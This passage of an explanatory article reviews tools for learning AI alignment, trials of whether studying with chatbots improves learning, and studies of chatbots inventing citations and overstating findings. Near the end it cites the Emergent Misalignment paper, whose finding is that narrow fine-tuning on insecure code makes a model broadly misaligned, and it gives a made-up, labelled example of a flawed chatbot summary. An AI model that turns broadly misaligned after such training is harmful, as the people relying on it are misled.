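The selection in that copy was narrow, though. At least six of the items were issues of Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another five, mostly about policy, were by writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Few of the items were research papers. The summaries also assume a lot of background knowledge, and one mentions "Löbian cooperation" without explaining it. The feed won't teach that background, but a learner could take an unfamiliar item to a general assistant.

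*The Guardrail* covers papers more thoroughly. It is a free site that collects new arXiv papers every day and uses Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's models, to select those relevant to AI safety. The model then sorts them into ten areas and 52 narrower tags and summarises each abstract. The site also covers 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences, and picks a weekly top ten based on significance and novelty. Its creator says the model's selection "isn't perfect" but thinks it catches most things. Because the site covers papers, it misses posts that appear only on the forums.

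### What LessWrong readers wanted

In 2024 a LessWrong user proposed tutor bots for particular topics and polled readers on which topics to cover. Each bot would be preloaded with relevant texts, given suitable instructions, and tested more on its topic than a general assistant is on any one subject. The suggested topics included general existential risk from AI, agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions), natural latents, anthropics, applied game theory and techniques for clearer thinking. Readers could add topics and mark the ones they personally wanted to study. Several of these are specialised subjects on which beginners would find few textbooks.

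No set of topic tutors seems to have followed, but LessWrong's team built a more general tool, which it announced that year in *Seeking Beta Users for LessWrong-Integrated LLM Chat*. The tool added a Claude 3.5 Sonnet chat window to the site and automatically retrieved relevant posts as well as comments, which Stampy's dataset leaves out.

Many people who asked for access already wrote for the site and wanted to find earlier work related to their drafts, or posts that discussed the same idea under another name. Others wanted explanations of machine learning, readings for a meetup, or a model that would challenge their views. One wanted a full explanation of why people care about sparse autoencoders, and a developer replied that this was one of his usual test questions.

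The prototype searched only once per chat, so users had to start a new conversation for each new subject. It didn't work on phones. The team also had to pay Anthropic for every answer and hadn't worked out how to charge users, so only selected users got access. Later, a developer recalled that the prototype still used Claude 3.5 and thought it might need updating.

*JargonBot Beta Test* describes a more modest aid that LessWrong has also tried, in which a language model finds difficult terms in a draft post and defines each one. Readers see a definition only if the post's author approves it. This approval is useful in a field with so many disputed terms because it gives readers the author's intended meaning. A general chatbot can only infer that meaning or give the most common one.

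### The options side by side

The table compares tools that a newcomer can use without special permission. The entries for general assistants describe typical use, and companies often change these assistants' limits and features.

| Tool | Coverage | Freshness | Traceable sources | Cost | Who chooses the sources | Does it ask the learner questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info chatbot | Alignment papers, forum posts, blogs and its own written answers; no comments | Public dataset seems to end in late 2023; the live database may be newer | Links to the originals | Free | The site's volunteers | No, but it suggests questions to ask |
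| General assistant with web search or research reports | Whatever the search finds on the open web | Current | Links, usually | Free use with limits; more on paid plans | The search engine and the model | Sometimes, to clarify a request |
| ChatGPT study mode | The model's training and any uploads | Depends on the model and the uploads | Mainly when the learner uploads them | All plans, including free | The learner, for uploads | Yes |
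| NotebookLM | The uploaded documents | As new as the documents | Yes, to the uploads | Free version with limits | The learner | Mostly on request |
| Alignment Research Feed | Newsletters, posts, podcasts and some papers | Newest item in one copy dated 20 April 2026 | Names the original work | Free to read | The feed's operators | No |
| The Guardrail | arXiv, plus two conferences | Daily | Lists the papers themselves | Free | A language model, within those sources | No |

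None of these tools combines expert-chosen sources with questions for the learner. A student can combine them by uploading papers from a good reading list to ChatGPT and turning on study mode. This is a reasonable way to study, but finding a good list takes some knowledge of the field.

### What a dedicated chatbot can still add

A general assistant with web search is probably the better choice for recent research in 2026, because Stampy's documents may be almost three years old. AISafety.info still has the advantage of human-written answers to basic questions. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of tool on the same questions, so this is a judgement based on how they work.

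Learners would keep much of that value without a separate chatbot. One LessWrong user suggested connecting the forums to general assistants through an MCP server, a standard kind of program that lets an assistant request outside data. If AISafety.info did the same with its articles and dataset, learners could use them with a current model and wouldn't depend on volunteers to replace the chatbot's old one. The volunteers could spend their time on the collection, which already needs a maintainer. But a complete beginner, who could easily open a free website, is unlikely to set up such a connection.

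A dedicated chatbot also lets people who know the field see what learners ask and where the answers go wrong. A member of the LessWrong team once described a plan for posts that paired a short essay with a chatbot given extensive background text. The author could read the conversations and change the background text when readers misunderstood something. An alignment researcher can't do this with a stranger's ChatGPT conversations. Stampy's team can do something similar with its logs and recordings, but someone has to keep reading them and correcting the answers, and the project has little money for that.

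## Does studying with a language model speed learning?

A newcomer who says Claude helped them learn alignment faster could mean several things. They may have finished a task sooner, such as a paper summary or a coding exercise. They may have learned more from each hour of study and remembered it after closing the chat. Or they may have taken fewer months to make a first useful contribution, such as a replication that other researchers can use or a post about a real flaw in an argument.

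A gain on one of these measures can hide a loss on another. Someone who has Claude summarise a paper may save an hour and remember almost nothing. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, not yet peer reviewed, titled *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI performs, what remains?* that psychologists knew of the problem before chatbots existed. Conditions that help people do well during practice can leave them remembering less. Researchers therefore measure learning with an unaided test, which the learner takes without AI.

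There is no known trial of alignment learners, and apparently no survey of their speed, so the evidence has to come from students and programmers. Most trials in these groups measure knowledge, and a few also measure time on a task.

### What an effect of 0.3 SD means

Because trials use different tests, researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread:

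effect in SD = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / SD of the scores

If students average 60 on a test with a standard deviation (SD) of 20, a group that averages 66 is 0.3 SD ahead. When scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

The same difference in marks gives a larger effect size when the scores are close together, so it helps to look at the marks themselves as well.

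### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the experiment most like a newcomer's first evening with an alignment topic. In spring 2025, the researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about a randomly assigned topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Most students knew little about their topic and got only about 30 percent right on a short test beforehand.

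All the students received an introductory text and could search the web. Randomly selected students could also use AI, and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o already open on their computers. Proctors watched the others to make sure they didn't use a chatbot.

All the students then took a five-question test without AI, notes or the internet. About a week later they came back to take a ten-question test and write a second essay, both unannounced and again without help.

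On the first test, which had five questions, students without AI access answered 56.3 percent correctly. Access raised the average by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD), from about 2.8 correct answers to about 3.2, or roughly one extra correct answer for every three students.

A week later, students without access averaged 50.0 percent on a ten-question test, and those with access scored 3.9 points higher. This lead is 0.39 of a question, about the same as the 0.36 on the first test, but the second test was twice as long, and the gain fell to 0.21 standard deviations. The later result is also less certain. If AI access made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7 times in 100, compared with 2 in 100 for the first test.

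Students without AI improved by about 26 points during the 35-minute session, and students with access to AI improved 28 percent more. If people learned at a constant rate, that extra learning would take roughly ten more minutes of study without AI. People usually learn fastest at the start, so it may take somewhat longer.

About 30 percent of the students with access to ChatGPT never used it. Contractor and Reyes estimate a larger gain of 10.4 points on the first test, or half a question, for students who used it because they were allowed to.

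Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. Students with AI access broke the rules more often, and the effect fell to 0.15 SD when the researchers excluded everyone who admitted doing so. They estimate that violations explain about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain measured after a week is more reliable in this respect.

Contractor and Reyes call their effect large because the median effect across 747 trials of educational programmes is 0.10 SD. But those trials used standardised tests, which cover far more than one topic. Scores are much easier to raise on a test about what a student read a few minutes ago. Their comparison with structured human tutoring, which has an effect of about 0.29 SD, has a similar weakness.

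The students were poor judges of the effect. Those with access to AI scored better than those without, but rated their own knowledge no higher. Students without access guessed that AI would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured gain. An alignment learner's sincere belief that Claude doubled their speed is therefore weak evidence that it did.

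The trial also can't show whether AI saves time, because most students used the full 35 minutes. At home, students with AI access might have stopped early. In the trial, they spent a smaller share of the session writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they enjoyed the session more. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

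### Asking for explanations or for the essay

A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted the users into groups. The largest group worked with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain concepts. A small group had it do the work, mainly drafting and editing the essay, and others did both. The table shows, in standard deviations (SD), how each group compared with the students who had no access. A minus sign means the group did worse.

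| How students used ChatGPT | Share of users | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mainly for explanations | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Did both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Had it do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage was gone. Students who had it do some of the work and also asked it for explanations seem to have remembered about as much as those who mostly asked for explanations. Having the AI draft a paragraph may therefore do little harm to someone who also tries to understand the subject.

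About 70 students used the account provided, and only about six of them had ChatGPT do the work. Those students chose to use it that way, so they may have had little interest in carbon capture and might have forgotten the material anyway.

Stronger evidence comes from trials in which researchers steer people towards one way of using a tool. Contractor and Reyes found six, in which researchers had, for example, told a chatbot to withhold answers, advised students on how to use it, or required them to take notes. In four trials, students steered towards doing more of the thinking scored between 0.13 and 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In the other two, steering made no clear difference. In one of those, students who received written advice pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam. So how people use a tool appears to affect their learning, but advice alone may not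 change their use enough.

### The same model with the opposite result

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, also used GPT-4o and a 35-minute limit, and found that AI reduced learning. They had 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years of experience, complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution.

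The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, according to Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works. With so few people, a two-minute gap could easily be chance. Both groups took a quiz about Trio immediately afterwards, without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the AI group's average would be lower than about 77 percent of the other group's scores.

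The largest gap was on quiz questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required understanding its main ideas, which the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think resolving errors independently is probably why the group without AI learned more.

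Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant. Four people had it write everything, and they averaged 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. Another four repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code, and they took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, which was faster than the average programmer without AI and about as high a score.

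The highest score, 86 percent, came from two people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. They did better than those who stopped once the code ran, though two people are too few to establish much. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. These instructions and rewards may explain part of the difference between the two trials, since a programmer who will never use Trio again has little reason to study it when an assistant can finish the job.

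### From crutch to tutor

Schoolchildren using an ordinary chatbot face a similar temptation. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students. One worked like the standard ChatGPT. The other was instructed to protect learning and gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

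During practice, students with the ordinary version earned grades 48 percent higher than students without AI, and those with the hint-giving version earned grades 127 percent higher. After the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary version earned grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 60, those who had used the ordinary version would average about 50.

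The hint-giving version largely prevented the harm, but it doesn't seem to have produced a benefit. Its users learned no more than the students who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, even though their practice grades were more than twice as high. Students with AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which fits the Middlebury students' poor guesses.

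An AI tutor with more preparation did better at Harvard. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* describes how Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller compared it with physics classes in autumn 2023. In the first week, one group of the 194 students attended a lesson in class while the other studied at home with the tutor, and in the second week they swapped. The students averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class.

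The researchers described the improvement during the lesson as about double with the tutor. This implies that students started at about 2.8 and gained 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. Students also needed less time with the tutor, according to Riva and colleagues, which makes this one of the few trials to find both faster study and more learning.

Kestin built the tutor on OpenAI's GPT API and wrote instructions for each lesson. KQED reports that he told it to have students try a problem before it gave the answer, and that he supplied it with the feedback notes he planned to use in class. The class was a strong comparison because students worked on problems together, received feedback, and heard the lecturer's explanations only after they had tried.

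But students with the tutor also worked alone, at home and at their own pace, and any of these could have helped. The result is weak evidence of how much someone would learn by opening Claude and asking what inner alignment is, because nobody has planned that person's lesson. An introductory alignment course could come closer to the study's conditions by writing tutor instructions for each week's readings.

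Medly, a commercial tutor for English secondary schools, is more like a dedicated alignment chatbot because its language models draw on material chosen for the subject. Unlike Stampy, it also sets exercises and marks written answers. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, randomly assigned science students to about 30 minutes a week with Medly or the same amount of revision by any other means. After four weeks, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the other group averaged 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

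Of the 929 students who started, 285 never took the final test, and a larger share of them came from the group without Medly. If the students who left that group differed from those who left the Medly group, the comparison could overstate or understate Medly's effect. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### A trial across 19 universities

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let each instructor decide which AI tools to build. They randomly assigned classes to get their tools immediately or a term later. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026, mostly in applied science and mathematics, including statistics and machine learning.

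In 19 classes the instructors built a coach that asked students questions, and in 18 they built a tutor for practice and feedback. Some built simulated people for students to talk to, such as stakeholders in a business. Most instructors required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI would answer, but this didn't always work. One instructor rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, and it still gave answers away.

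Li and colleagues measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. They compared each class's results with those from earlier years, then compared how much results changed in classes with and without the new tools. Learning rose by 0.32 SD when they analyzed individual students and by 0.26 SD when they analyzed whole classes.

The trial is less precise than one might expect with 7,200 students, because the researchers assigned classes rather than individuals. Their estimate for learning rests on 44 classes during the experiment, counting each term separately, plus 67 from earlier terms. In the student analysis, the 95 percent confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, so the true gain could be tiny or very large.

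Li and colleagues credit the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but no class in the trial received a generic chatbot for comparison, so the trial can't show that the instructors' designs caused the gain. It also can't show which of the tools worked. Students could already use ChatGPT in 2025, so the gain is probably relative to whatever they were doing with it before.

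The tools made no detectable difference to students' recorded activity or course evaluations. But in a separate survey, which fewer than half of those invited answered, 16 times as many students thought the tools had improved the course as thought they had made it worse.

### Why do the results differ?

The table lists the trials by what learners used, what they would otherwise have done, and how they performed afterwards.

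| Trial | Model or tool | What the comparison group did | Who did the thinking with AI | Result on the test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Read and searched the web | Mostly the student | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 SD after a week |
| Shen and Tamkin | Coding assistant with GPT-4o | Used instructions and web search | Often the AI | −0.74 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | GPT-4 | Practised without AI | Often the AI | Grades 17% lower |
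| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving chatbot | GPT-4 | Practised without AI | Mostly the student | About the same |
| Harvard physics trial | Tutor built on a GPT model | Attended an active class | Mostly the student | 4.4 points against 3.6 |
| Harrison and colleagues | Medly | Revised by other means | Mostly the student | +0.33 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by instructors | Took the course without the new tools | Mostly the student | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

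The column on who did the thinking is a judgement based on each trial's design and results, but it separates the gains from the losses fairly well. Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model in which students can learn by reading and by writing. An AI tutor helps the student learn more from each minute of reading, because they can ask about whatever they don't understand. An AI that writes the essay removes one reason to read, because the essay will be good even if the student knows nothing. The net result depends on which effect is stronger.

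The effect on learning also depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. At Middlebury it mostly took over drafting, and students spent more of their time reading, which helped with questions about facts and concepts. In the Trio experiment it dealt with the errors, and the quiz tested whether people could find errors. A newcomer probably loses little by asking Claude to fix the grammar of their notes, but if they ask it to find the gap in an argument, they lose practice at a skill they will need as a researcher.

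The comparison group also affects the result. Harrison and colleagues used a tutor to replace unsupervised revision, which many students do badly, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The Harvard study compared its tutor with a carefully prepared class. A trial of Google's LearnLM used human tutors as one comparison. A newcomer can't learn from these studies how a chatbot compares with a good alignment textbook or a weekly reading group, and a person studying alone may have neither.

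Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same trial depending on whether people can use the AI during the test. Bastani and colleagues would have reported a very large success if they had stopped after the practice sessions. Riva and colleagues describe experiments with 1,222 people in which researchers took away an AI assistant after about ten minutes. People who had used it then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than those who never had it. Frustration at losing the tool may explain some of that difference. Testing people a week later, as at Middlebury, partly avoids this problem.

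Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other trials in which learners took tests unaided, and found a small average gain of 0.19 SD. That average covers heavily restricted tutors as well as ordinary chatbots, so a newcomer may gain more or less.

The models in these trials are also old. Students in 2023 used GPT-4, and the Middlebury students used GPT-4o in 2025. Harrison and colleagues warn that a trial's results can be accurate for the version tested but become less and less informative about the version people use now. However, a meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The student's behavior may limit learning more than the model's knowledge does. A better model explains more accurately, but it also does more of the student's work when the student lets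 it.

### Would alignment learners gain as much?

Most people who teach themselves alignment are adults who chose the subject, and nobody grades them. In Contractor and Reyes's model, this makes them less likely to hand the work to a chatbot, because they value knowing the material. Their results should therefore look more like those of the students who asked for explanations. But when they write fellowship applications, course exercises or forum posts, often to a deadline, they have much the same reason to delegate as an undergraduate with an essay due.

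Age and experience don't prevent the problem. Shen and Tamkin's participants were working programmers, and 12 of the 24 whose AI use they classified fell into the three low-scoring groups. But those programmers had no lasting interest in the library, whereas someone who hopes to work in alignment will need what they learn.

The benefit may depend on the subject. Blockchain and CRISPR have good encyclopedia articles, so the Middlebury students without AI had a decent alternative. An alignment learner without AI may have to piece an idea together from forum posts, so a chatbot could save them more time. But models are less reliable on such obscure ideas. Newcomers also have nobody to mark their answers, while Middlebury students lost marks on the tests if they had learned something false.

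The essays are a better guide to questions on which experts disagree. For one prompt, students had to say which of three barriers to carbon capture was the most important, and more than one answer was defensible. A week later, students who had had AI access wrote essays that graders rated 0.24 SD higher, with the biggest improvement in their use of evidence and examples. This result is also uncertain, because a gap that large would occur about 8 times in 100 if AI made no difference.

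The graders were a language model and people recruited online who had advanced degrees but weren't specialists in the topics. Such graders would probably give a high mark to someone who explained deceptive alignment clearly, with good examples, using only Google DeepMind's definition. An alignment researcher might mark that person down for not knowing that others use the term more broadly. These trials can show that learners get better at explaining a subject, but not that they discover which parts of the explanation are disputed.

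Shen and Tamkin's results apply most directly to newcomers who run experiments on language models, because they often have to learn an unfamiliar Python library, which is almost exactly the task in that trial. The safest approach seems to be asking the assistant how the library works and fixing errors without its help. Some newcomers will instead use coding agents, which write and run programs with little human input. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less that way, but they didn't test it.

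Learners can also test themselves the way these trials did. A day after studying a paper with a chatbot, they can write down from memory the paper's main argument and the best objection to it, then compare their notes with the paper. This takes ten minutes and is better evidence of learning than feeling that they understood the paper.

None of these trials measures how soon people do useful research. The nearest evidence comes from other professions. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. On a later task without AI, the seniors did better than colleagues who hadn't used it, but the juniors showed no average gain. The seniors may have known enough to recognise what was good in the AI's drafts and remember it. If so, newcomers would learn the least from a chatbot even though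 it would help them the most on their first projects. However, one experiment in one profession is weak evidence for this.

Interviews with junior software developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) suggest that AI can shorten parts of onboarding. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers asked AI instead of senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still asked senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and overall system design. Most felt they learned less deeply than they would by reading and by trial and error.

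An alignment newcomer's questions probably divide in a similar way. A chatbot can explain what a sparse autoencoder is in a minute, whereas a newcomer might once have waited days for a reply on a forum. Choosing a problem worth six months of work requires a sense of what others have tried and why they stopped, and much of that is never published. Chatbots may help newcomers reach this harder kind of question sooner without helping them settle it any faster.

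## How often are the answers wrong, and can a newcomer tell?

People who study alignment with a chatbot usually have to find its mistakes themselves. They can catch some in seconds with a search engine, but they may miss others even after looking at the source.

| Error | How it usually arises | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The model produces a plausible author, title and year from memory | Search for the exact title |
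| Real source that doesn't support the claim | The model attaches a related work, or one it hasn't opened | Open the source and find the passage |
| Summary broader than the finding | The model drops the conditions under which researchers got the result | Compare the summary with the methods and results |
| Outdated claim | The training data or document collection ends before later work | Look for newer papers that cite the source |
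| Two meanings merged | The model combines texts that use one term differently | Find each author's own definition |

The errors further down the table are harder to check. Anyone can search for a title, but a reader looks for a second definition only if they suspect there is one. Researchers have mostly measured the errors that are easy to check, so much more is known about invented citations than about merged definitions.

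### Inventing references

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. Software searched for every title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invented if it found no close match. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, invented 14 percent of its references, and the worst, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, invented 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 22 percent, GPT-5 51 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59 percent. People rechecked 400 references that the software had rejected and agreed with it on 392.

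The task probably raised these rates, because a model that knows five suitable papers still has to supply ten. Xu and colleagues call their figures a controlled baseline and don't claim they describe everyday use. The models tested are also at least a year old.

The kind of reference the models invented is more worrying for alignment learners. The share of references that were invented rose with the publication year they gave, from 28 percent for 2000 to 99 percent for 2025. When the researchers repeated a request, the titles that recurred were famous ones. Most of the alignment literature is less than ten years old and much of it is obscure, so a learner who asks a model for alignment papers from memory is asking for the kind of reference that models invent most often.

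Turning on web search had no consistent effect in that experiment. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found much lower rates of invented references in answers from models that could search. Rao and colleagues tried the links in answers from ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The share of invented links ranged from 3 to 13 percent across the systems. This method would also count a real page as invented if it had gone offline and nobody had archived it, but the researchers think they undercounted overall.

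Two of the ten systems were deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight ordinary assistants with search. Google's agent invented 13.3 percent, but OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent, less than most of the ordinary assistants did.

Search can't be credited with the whole drop from *GhostCite*'s rates to these, because the two studies measured different things and mostly tested different models. Xu and colleagues counted titles in lists generated on request, while Rao and colleagues counted links in answers to questions. Retrieving from a fixed collection, as Stampy's chatbot does, protects more reliably against invented links, but the chatbot can still misdescribe pages.

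Developers could remove most dead links from other assistants' answers. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links, and let them correct their answers. The share of links the program classified as dead fell from 5–16 percent to under 1 percent. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent, mostly because websites blocked it or were slow to respond. The researchers checked a sample of these, and nearly all were live or merely blocked.

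Asking a chatbot whether its references are real is a poor substitute for such a program. Xu and colleagues showed each of their 13 models 100 references, half of them real, with search switched on. The models judged 38 correctly on average, while random guessing would have gotten about 50 right. It is better for a learner to paste the title into a search engine.

A work that a model cites may exist even if a search doesn't find it. In *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), Li, Lin and Ma put blog posts and forum threads in a separate category because bibliographic databases can't confirm that they exist. Much of the alignment literature belongs in that category. Someone who can't find an Alignment Forum post on Google Scholar should search the forum before concluding that the model invented it.

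### The odds for a whole reading list

A low error rate matters more when an answer has many citations. If a model invents each citation with probability p, the chance of at least one invention among n citations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the chance p that a citation is invented is 5 percent, close to the average for ordinary assistants with search. The chance that all ten citations in a short reading list are real is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one is invented.

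Longer reports are more likely to contain an invented link, even with a better model. OpenAI's deep-research agent gave about 41 links per question and invented 3.5 percent of them. By the formula, a typical report would have a 77 percent chance of containing at least one invented link, and would contain 1.4 on average.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A model may get every reference right on a famous topic and invent most of them on an obscure one. In the extreme case, 5 percent of reading lists would be entirely invented and the rest perfect, so a list of ten would have a 5 percent chance of containing an invented reference, instead of 40 percent. The average would still be half an invented reference per list. The true chance for a learner's reading list is probably between 5 and 40 percent.

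### Real papers in the wrong place

A citation's link can work but lead to the wrong paper, and software that only tests links would miss the error. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a conference paper that cites a nonexistent article about chatbots for language learning. The article's title links to a real paper about a method for encoding text. The AE Studio entry in Arb Research's map also had false titles beside links to real works.

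Models with search also make mistakes about papers that exist. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a full reference to each. Only 51 percent of the references were correct in every detail. This is less serious for a learner than it sounds, because a missing issue number counted as an error and the models took only about 1 percent of details from a different work. But in some references the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had described another paper.

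These models got 93 percent of the details right for highly cited papers but only 65 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. On the recent papers, GPT-5 and Claude fell to about 55 percent, while Gemini scored 83 percent. Beginners tend to start with famous papers, so they may get a good first impression of the models and then meet more errors when they move on to current work.

There is less evidence on whether sources support the claims attached to them. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of search engines that write answers, in which the citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which deep-research systems had citation accuracy between 78 and 94 percent. The systems and methods differ, so the gap is a rough guide to progress at best. Even at 94 percent accuracy, two or three citations in a report with 40 would not support their claims.

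### Summaries that say too much

A model can summarise a real paper and cite it correctly but still leave out the conditions that limit the result. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: statements about particular patients turned into statements about patients in general, past-tense results put into the present tense, and findings turned into recommendations.

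One abstract, for example, reported that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 100 medical abstracts gave a broader conclusion than the abstract did in 48 cases, compared with 71 for Llama 3.3, 29 for DeepSeek and 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. DeepSeek's count rose to 67 and ChatGPT-4o's to 61, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 8.

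Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with medical experts who had summarised the same articles for a journal. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The experts were writing for other doctors, so this doesn't show that models exaggerate more than journalists do.

Some of these changes are harmless. For example, writing that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats, when the abstract says it "did not", counts as one of the three faults. Machine-learning papers often state their results in the present tense, so the medical rates probably don't carry over directly to alignment papers. Leaving out conditions is more serious, because an alignment result may hold only for one model and one set of test questions.

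Newer models still seem biased towards broad statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 favoured general claims without quantities for reporting science, while the people surveyed clearly disliked them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested models from this year on research reports that draw on many sources. Their software picks out each report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents for evidence on both sides. It then scores each conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

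The table gives the results for the five commercial systems on the largest of the four question sets.

| System | Conclusions that match the evidence | Materially overstated | Severely overstated (part of the previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 37% | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 19% | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 14% | 60% | 6% |
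| Gemini Deep Research | 2% | 93% | 35% |

Automated judges produced these scores, so a human expert might judge some conclusions differently. The percentages cover only a report's main conclusions, which are harder to get right than its plain facts. Still, a newcomer is most likely to remember those conclusions.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising research because its summaries stayed closest to the originals. In the newer test, both Claude models overstated more than either GPT-5.6 model. One test used a single paper and the other used many, but a learner still shouldn't rely on last year's advice about which brand overstates least.

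Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited. They think working with full documents reduces overstatement. But Luna did better than most other systems, so unopened pages can't explain most of the differences between them.

Summaries sometimes exaggerate a finding because the paper's abstract does. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. A tool that summarizes papers from their abstracts alone, as The Guardrail does, can therefore overstate a finding even when it reports the abstract accurately.

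### Checking a summary of one paper

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, is the kind of paper that a newcomer might ask a chatbot to summarise. This made-up answer is typical of what they could get:

> Betley and colleagues showed that training a language model on insecure code makes it misaligned in general. This confirms earlier warnings about deceptive alignment.

The paper exists, so searching for its title or following a link to it wouldn't reveal the error. A quick check of the topic wouldn't either, because the paper really is about narrow training that leads to broad misalignment.

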